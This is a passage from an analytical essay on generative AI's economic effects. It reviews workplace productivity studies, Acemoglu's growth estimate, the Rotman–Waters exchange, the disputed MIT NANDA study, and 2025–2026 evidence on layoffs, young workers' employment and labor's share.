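The experiment gives this hope only limited support. In the draft, 68 percent of the people using ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer without editing it. If good and bad writers both hand in the software's text, their grades will converge, but the bad writers won't have learned to write, and an employer might question whether he needs either group. The pieces were also short and required no knowledge of a particular company or client.

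### Whether beginners gain the most

Better evidence came from a real workplace. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company that was introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies. Because agents got the assistant at different times, the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it. The published version of *Generative AI at Work* (2025) reports that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about twice that. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

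Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, whose conversations had helped train it. New agents also seem to have learned from it. When the software broke down, those who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they started using it. This partly answers the objection that people in the writing experiment may simply have copied.

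Later studies of similar jobs mostly had similar results. In an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that support agents with an AI assistant replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, and customers had to write less. This extends the finding about speed to another kind of customer service, but not the finding about beginners. Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained more.

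For a while, evidence also supported the other side of the pattern, that experts gain little from AI. In early 2025 the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and allowed AI on a randomly chosen half. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. By early 2026 METR thought newer tools were probably making such programmers faster.

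Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in Kenya, where they gave small business owners an AI adviser they could message from their phones. Owners who had been doing well raised their performance by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. A likely reason is that a support agent only has to accept a suggested reply to a familiar problem, whereas the owner of a struggling business has to decide which advice to follow. If so, AI helps beginners most when the problems are familiar and good answers already exist. That would weaken the case for Autor's idea of moving people into health care, where judgment matters a great deal.

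(A widely publicized 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, also found that AI helped the best workers most, in this case materials scientists. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, so the paper shouldn't count either way.)

Even where beginners become more productive, they may not earn more. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that this depends on which part of a job the machine takes over. If it does the expert part, more people can do the job, so employment may rise while pay falls. Satellite navigation did something like this to London's taxi trade, where drivers used to need years to memorize the streets. If the machine does the simple part, the rest of the job demands more expertise, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. Autor and Thompson warn that a government which retrains everyone "exposed" to AI could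 move people out of jobs whose wages are about to rise.

This makes the narrowing gap in the early experiments look less clearly good. A tool that lets a novice match a veteran also makes the veteran's experience less valuable. Novices benefit only if they are hired, and payroll data from 2025 suggest employers were hiring them less often in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### Compton's essay and Musk's genie

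In January 2024 Rotman returned to whether there would be enough jobs at all. *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs. We've been here before* centers on an essay that Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT, wrote for the same magazine in December 1938. About a fifth of American workers were unemployed at the time. Automatic switching was eliminating telephone operator jobs, among the most common for young women, and many people blamed machines for the Depression.

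Compton wrote that for "industry as a whole", "technological unemployment is a myth", because technology had created many new industries and had made goods cheap enough for far more people to buy. But he thought it could be a very serious problem for a town whose mill had closed or for people whose craft had become obsolete. Both claims can be true because the new jobs can appear in other towns and go to other people.

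Rotman updated the first half with a calculation by Autor and colleagues that 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in types of work that had not existed in 1940. They also found that much of the new work before 1980 was middle-paid factory and office work, while more of it since then has gone to well-paid professionals and, to a lesser extent, low-paid service workers. Since 1980, they found, automation had been eroding demand for labor faster than before, but new kinds of work had not been adding to it any faster.

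Elon Musk took the opposite view. In November 2023 he told Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that there would come a time when "no job is needed". He said AI would be a "magic genie" and everyone would have a "universal high income". Fortune (2023) reported that he also said stories about wish-granting genies usually end badly and people without careers might struggle to find meaning, although he thought the change would probably be good overall. According to the summary in Best of AI's *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs* (2024), Rotman answered that there is no convincing evidence for such a future and that talk of the end of work is a distraction. In its blurb for the article, reposted as *The Big Story* (2024), the magazine recommended understanding economics over "conjuring up genies and monsters".

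Rotman was right about the evidence, but history doesn't disprove Musk's prediction either. New jobs appeared after 1938 because people could always do things that machines couldn't. Musk was predicting machines that could do the new jobs too, and even Miller and Atkinson had seen little need for human labor in that case. Rotman's point about distraction is stronger. Whatever happens eventually, some mill towns will be in trouble first, and companies and governments can do something about that now.

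The 2024 article has a soothing headline, and the line beneath it says Compton is "still right", but in the text Rotman writes that by January 2017 it was clear Compton's optimism "needed to be rethought". The 2013 article had instead paired an alarming headline with a fairly calm text. By 2017, Rotman explains, industrial robots had eliminated many well-paid factory jobs in places like the Rust Belt. He had found little evidence of this in 2013, but Acemoglu and Restrepo had since published their research on robots, and the local harm they found fits Compton's distinction. So Rotman had become more certain about past damage while still doubting that work as a whole would disappear. He had also become more willing to say who was responsible. He ends the 2024 article by calling the future of work a choice and asking AI companies to put the public's interest before quick profits.

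### Acemoglu's estimate

*How to fine-tune AI for prosperity*, from August 2024, returns to growth. According to its subtitle, AI could lead to a booming economy, but only after "some serious course corrections". Acemoglu had circulated one of the gloomiest estimates of what would happen without them a few months earlier. He uses a simple rule. If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy as a whole saves about 0.1 percent. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this to every task that AI might affect:

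productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saved on each

The first number, about 20 percent, comes from the exposure study by Eloundou and her coauthors. The second, 23 percent, comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT, who asked which visual inspection tasks a company could save money by handing to a computer. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy that AI affects within ten years, about 4.6 percent.

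Acemoglu estimated the saving in labor costs by averaging the 40 percent from Noy and Zhang with the 14 percent in the draft of *Generative AI at Work*, which gives 27 percent. Since labor is a little more than half the cost of these tasks, their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The result is a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high. Writing an email is easy for AI to learn because there are many examples and anyone can see whether the result is good. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is much harder. To allow for such tasks, he lowers the gain to 0.53 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. In his estimate, gross domestic product rises by more because companies also invest in more equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the range as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

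Goldman Sachs had forecast in 2023 that generative AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth for a decade, or about 16 percent in total, once most companies were using it. This forecast and Acemoglu's don't measure quite the same thing, but most of the gap between them comes from their assumptions. The next table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's numbers one at a time and then all together.

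| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's numbers | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI saves twice as much | 20% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Companies build the extra software | 47% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| Every exposed task is worth automating | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All three | 47% | 100% | 28.8% | 13.5% |

Since the formula only multiplies, doubling any one number doubles the result. The share worth automating matters most because it has so much room to rise, and it also has the weakest basis. Svanberg and her colleagues used the costs of the time and studied computer vision, which a company usually had to spend a lot to adapt to each task. A language model can do thousands of different tasks with little adaptation. There's no strong reason to expect the same 23 percent for language models, and even less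 reason to expect the share to stay there for ten years.

The other two numbers also depend on old AI. Eloundou and her coauthors made their ratings in early 2023, with GPT-4 in mind. Noy and Zhang's participants used the first public version of ChatGPT, and the support agents used a still older model. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework with newer studies and estimated a gain of about 1.5 percent by 2035, more than twice his figure but far below Goldman's.

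*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises a different objection, that Acemoglu's formula excludes the most important ways AI could raise growth even though he claims to cover its whole effect on the economy. Acemoglu mentions that AI might speed up science or create new products, but he doesn't expect either to matter much within ten years. So his estimate omits both the new goods that Brynjolfsson considers most valuable and the faster invention that had made Rotman hopeful in 2019. The 0.66 percent figure is best read as a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 could save on existing work.

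Acemoglu argues that AI could produce much larger gains if companies stopped concentrating on humanlike conversation and built tools that give workers reliable information. An electrician facing an unfamiliar fault, for instance, could use software that shows how others have fixed similar ones. *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), which he wrote with Autor and Simon Johnson, proposes ways for the government to encourage such tools. The government would tax workers and machines equally, pay for research on tools that complement people, and employ its own AI experts, who could advise schools and hospitals on what to buy. The last proposal might have the largest effect, because public money pays for much of American education and health care, and AI companies would have a reason to build what those buyers asked for.

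Acemoglu was still making the same complaint in 2026 about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In *AI agents are not your coworkers*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's excerpt from MIT Technology Review, he calls marketing them as replacements for people "a losing proposition" and says developers have not designed them to improve what people can do.

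## The December 2025 exchange and the evidence since

On December 1, 2025, MIT Technology Review and the Financial Times published *The State of AI: Welcome to the economic singularity*, an exchange between Rotman and Richard Waters, a Financial Times columnist. Despite the title, neither predicted an explosion of growth, and Waters began his last reply by noting that they both sounded cautious.

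### What Rotman and Waters argued

Waters opened by saying that generative AI's effects had been uneven. It had transformed programming, but most companies had gained little, and he cited an MIT study in which 95 percent of projects produced no return. He thought this might be the usual delay while companies reorganize. He was encouraged that US productivity growth had passed 2 percent in 2024, after more than fifteen years between 1 and 1.5 percent, but he couldn't tell whether this would last or how much AI had contributed.

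Rotman replied that the "bottom line" was whether AI could make the economy grow, which means raising productivity. He had judged digital technology this way since 2016, but he was now less patient. He offered a counterexample to the J curve, the prediction that AI will hold productivity down before raising it. Information technology sped up productivity growth in the mid-1990s, but growth had been dismal since the mid-2000s, despite smartphones, social media and Uber.

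Rotman's smartphone counterexample is weaker than he suggests. The J curve applies to technologies that companies reorganize around, and few factories or hospitals reorganized around the smartphone. Brynjolfsson could answer that the computer was the general-purpose technology and that it did lead to a boom. But anyone who argues this way can decide afterwards which technologies counted. Rotman's example does show that nearly everyone can adopt a technology without much effect on growth for almost twenty years.

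The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, later divided the debate over AI and jobs into alarmed, patient and excited camps. Rotman shared the patient camp's doubts about the technology, but he didn't expect time alone to help. Following Acemoglu, he thought AI companies were building the wrong products. A better product might let a factory worker photograph a faulty machine and ask an AI agent what to do. But the large companies weren't interested in such mundane problems, and models trained mostly on the internet weren't much use for them. Rotman also worried that the layoffs some companies were blaming on AI were just short-term cost cutting.

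Waters ended with a more hopeful forecast from the consulting firm McKinsey, which thought AI could reach 60 percent of existing work, compared with Acemoglu's 20 percent, and could raise productivity by as much as 3.4 percent a year. McKinsey's numbers aren't really comparable with Acemoglu's. Its 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, gives 3.4 percentage points as the top of a range for every kind of automation combined, including robots, and assumes that displaced workers find other jobs. For generative AI alone, McKinsey's range was 0.1 to 0.6 points a year. The top of that range is still about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, but the bottom is close to it.

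### The 95 percent study

Both men relied on the 95 percent figure, which Rotman called "telling". It comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). NANDA, a project begun at the MIT Media Lab, develops ways for AI agents to work together. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, NANDA's researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

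MIT NANDA asked about two kinds of tools, with very different results.

| Kind of tool | Companies that looked into it | Companies that put it to use | Share of pilots that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tools such as ChatGPT | Over 80% | Nearly 40% | About 83% |
| Custom or specialized tools | 60% | 5% | 25% |

The famous 95 percent figure includes every organization outside the 5 percent in the second row. But only 20 percent of the organizations had tried a custom tool, so most of the 95 percent had never run a pilot. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out that about a quarter of the companies that ran one succeeded.

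"Zero return" is also wrong. MIT NANDA counted a custom tool as successful only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that modestly repaid its cost would have counted as a failure. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, made this objection soon after the study appeared and found no further support in the text for the 95 percent figure. According to Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), Werbach wanted MIT NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

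The sample is also tiny. Wiblin thinks the 5 percent probably represents two or three of the 52 organizations. If it was three, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent, even if MIT NANDA had picked the organizations at random, which it hadn't. Wiblin's higher figure of 25 percent is even less certain because it amounts to about three successes in ten pilots, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

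MIT NANDA also had a stake in the answer. It concluded that custom tools fail because they don't remember or learn, and recommended the kind of agent systems its own members were developing. MIT's press office later described the study as unpublished and not peer-reviewed.

Other surveys don't settle how often AI projects pay off. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts the 95 percent figure with a Wharton report from two months later, in which 75 percent of companies already saw a positive return. Fortune (2025) cites an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42 percent of their generative AI pilots. A failure rate like that seems more believable than either extreme, though such surveys mostly depend on executives' opinions of their own projects.

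Rotman's argument doesn't depend much on the statistic. Probably few companies had specialized AI that noticeably changed their results by mid-2025, and a manufacturing executive told MIT NANDA that "nothing fundamental has shifted" in his company's operations. But workers at more than 90 percent of the companies were regularly using their own chatbot accounts for work, a finding that counts against Rotman. He thought these general models weren't all that helpful, yet many users preferred them to the specialized tools their employers had bought.

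### Productivity since the exchange

Waters was right that growth had improved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Growth averaged 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Ten years of growth at 2.1 percent would leave output per hour about 8 percent higher than the old rate would. That would be a substantial gain, but growth would still be well below the 2.8 percent of the computer boom.

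Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a larger number, but it is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9 percent in those three months, which would come to 3.6 percent if it continued at that pace for a year. The previous quarter's annual rate was 1.4 percent, so growth over a full year is a better guide.

It is much harder to say how much of this is due to AI. The rebound had begun by 2024, but a Census Bureau survey early that year found only about 5 percent of American businesses using AI to produce goods or services. Some workers were certainly using chatbots without their employers' knowledge, but AI can hardly explain most of the initial improvement. Weak hiring also makes AI's effect harder to judge. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests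 that it may be holding productivity back, presumably because companies need staff to expand. But a company that keeps selling more without hiring will show higher output per hour, whether it uses AI or just works its existing staff harder.

Brynjolfsson was more confident. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, and that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J curve to the harvest phase. If he were right, one would expect the figures since then to show growth accelerating, but the 2.1 percent is at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI could still be raising growth while something else slows it, but the national figures can't show this.

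So Rotman's description of productivity growth as dismal was already a little out of date when he wrote it. His doubt about AI's contribution has held up better, mainly because nobody has found a reliable way to measure that contribution.

### Factories

Manufacturing was Rotman's main example of an industry that AI companies neglect, but quarterly productivity figures for one industry vary too much for us to learn anything about AI from them. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which seems to support him, but Newsroom America gives 2.4 percent for the quarter before.

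Microsoft and Siemens announced an AI assistant for factories in 2023, and Google has developed models for controlling robots, so it is an exaggeration to call the large technology companies uninterested. Rotman's claim is more defensible if he means that these products receive much less attention than chatbots and coding tools. That may simply be because software is easier. A coding tool can test its own code in seconds, whereas a repair on a production line requires a person and a spare part, and may take an afternoon.

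Better tools for factories would also have a limited effect on Rotman's own test. Manufacturing is about a tenth of US output. Even if AI raised its productivity growth by two percentage points a year, a remarkable success, growth in the whole economy would rise by only about 0.2 points. Health care is larger and has at least as much room to improve, so the nurses Rotman also mentioned are probably a better example than the factory workers.

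Two weeks after the exchange, Rotman wrote about people who do want to use AI on physical problems. For *AI materials discovery now needs to move into the real world*, he visited Lila Sciences, one of several startups building automated laboratories where AI helps choose experiments. Another, Periodic Labs, has founders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into these companies, but they had not yet produced a major commercial material. As in 2019, Rotman was hopeful about AI in the laboratory, but it was still difficult to make the materials that the software suggested.

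### More code and better agents

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effect, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

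One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review it, test it and talk to customers. If AI speeds up only the coding, then

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − coding's share of the time + coding's share of the time ÷ speedup)

An increase of 180 percent means coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding took 36 percent of the time, output would rise by 30 percent, the same as the increase in releases. Even if coding became instantaneous, output would rise by only about 56 percent, because the other 64 percent of the work would take as long as before. The 36 percent was chosen to fit, and the calculation assumes that more activity means faster work, so this only illustrates the mechanism. But it explains how programmers can honestly report that AI has transformed their work while their companies see much smaller gains.

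AI agents may ease this limit, since they can also do the testing and reviewing. Rotman had set aside "the prospect of agents to do tedious everyday tasks" in the December 2025 exchange, but agents improved enormously over the next year. By late 2026, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI reported on the research tasks its staff gave to its agents. Of those that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. They were still uneven, succeeding at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

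This progress badly weakens Rotman's claim that large general models aren't much use for ordinary work. It also makes the 95 percent study an even poorer guide, because the companies in it were reporting on the tools of 2024 and early 2025. The reply to his counterexample is now stronger, since no smartphone app could take over a day of a programmer's work. But the progress doesn't affect his test of economic growth, because a company can have an excellent agent and still take years to change how it makes decisions. Many companies appear to have barely started, judging by the software figures.

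### Layoffs and young workers

There was good reason to doubt what companies said about layoffs. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, months after its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would shrink its office staff. Jassy then told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted about 1.2 million announced job cuts in the United States in 2025. Employers attributed roughly 55,000 of them to AI.

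The payments company Block is harder to interpret. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and gave AI tools as the reason. But Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, so it may also have been undoing years of rapid hiring. Executives have a motive for mentioning AI, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about past mistakes.

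Rotman distinguished cost cutting from higher productivity a little too sharply. If a company can serve the same customers with fewer people, its productivity has risen. The gain is false only if service gets worse, the remaining staff work unpaid hours, or the company soon has to hire people back.

Layoffs may be the wrong measure, because a company can also stop hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked employment by age using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, which covered millions of workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent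 from its peak.

A company in trouble might cut all its young staff, so the economists also compared more exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still fell by 13 percent relative to the less exposed ones. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and young people's employment didn't fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly use it to augment their own work. This difference is the best support for the distinction Rotman has drawn since 2013 between automating work and augmenting it.

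Comparing jobs within a company doesn't prove that AI was the cause. It removes the effect of anything that affects the whole company, but not of something that affects one occupation everywhere. For example, technology firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and then interest rates rose. The economists found a similar decline after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, which weakens that explanation. The timing is still a problem for the AI explanation, because the decline began soon after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers had changed anything.

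Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time on average, far less than in the early experiments. They detected no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

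These findings can both be true. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and mainly reflect people who already had jobs, whereas the American decline affected people trying to get their first. The affected group is also small. Suppose that Americans aged 22 to 25 hold about 8 percent of jobs, and that a fifth of these are in the most exposed occupations. A 13 percent loss there would reduce total employment by only 0.2 percent, too little to notice in the national figures. The evidence on AI and jobs is inconclusive, according to a Brookings Institution review. That seems right for employment as a whole, but there is enough evidence about young workers to be worried for them.

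### Labor's share

The income figures for 2026 look worse for workers than the job figures do. In the third quarter, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the United States, the International Business Times reported in December 2026. That share was on course to be below half for the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929.

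Newsroom America's figures show how this can happen. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, while unit labor costs, which are what employers pay in wages and benefits for each unit of output, fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. Multiplying the two changes gives the growth in hourly pay:

1.036 × 0.993 ≈ 1.029

Hourly pay therefore rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent before adjusting for inflation, more slowly than inflation-adjusted output per hour. When companies pay less for the labor in each unit and don't cut their prices, more of the income goes to profits.

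AI can't have caused most of the long decline, because labor's share was above 55 percent in 2000 and had fallen well below that before ChatGPT existed. The measure also counts executives' salaries as labor income and leaves out most of what self-employed people earn. But if AI does replace more work than it creates, we would expect labor's share to fall, and it could fall for years without any rise in unemployment.

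### The economists in 2026

Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson returned to this problem in February 2026 with *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Hamilton Project, a policy group at Brookings. They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skill and expertise more valuable. This is a stricter standard than augmentation, since faster workers aren't necessarily better paid.

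They distinguish tools that create new tasks for people from tools that automate existing tasks and from "expertise-leveling" tools, which let a beginner do work that used to require a veteran. The customer service assistant in Brynjolfsson's study was probably an expertise-leveling tool. They think only new tasks are clearly good for workers, because new tasks create demand for skills that machines don't yet have. They repeat their 2023 calls for equal taxes and for public funding of tools that create new tasks, especially in health care and education, and add that workers should have some rights over the expertise that companies use to train AI.

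Brynjolfsson also wants AI to augment workers, but by 2026 he was much more optimistic than Acemoglu about growth. Autor, who expected pay to rise in some exposed jobs and fall in others, was somewhere in between.

Progress in AI agents makes the proposal more urgent and harder to carry out. A new task protects workers only while people do it better than machines, and an agent that can learn a job in months may not leave them much time. Public spending on AI for nurses and teachers seems the safest part of the plan, because patients and pupils would benefit even if the new tasks didn't last.
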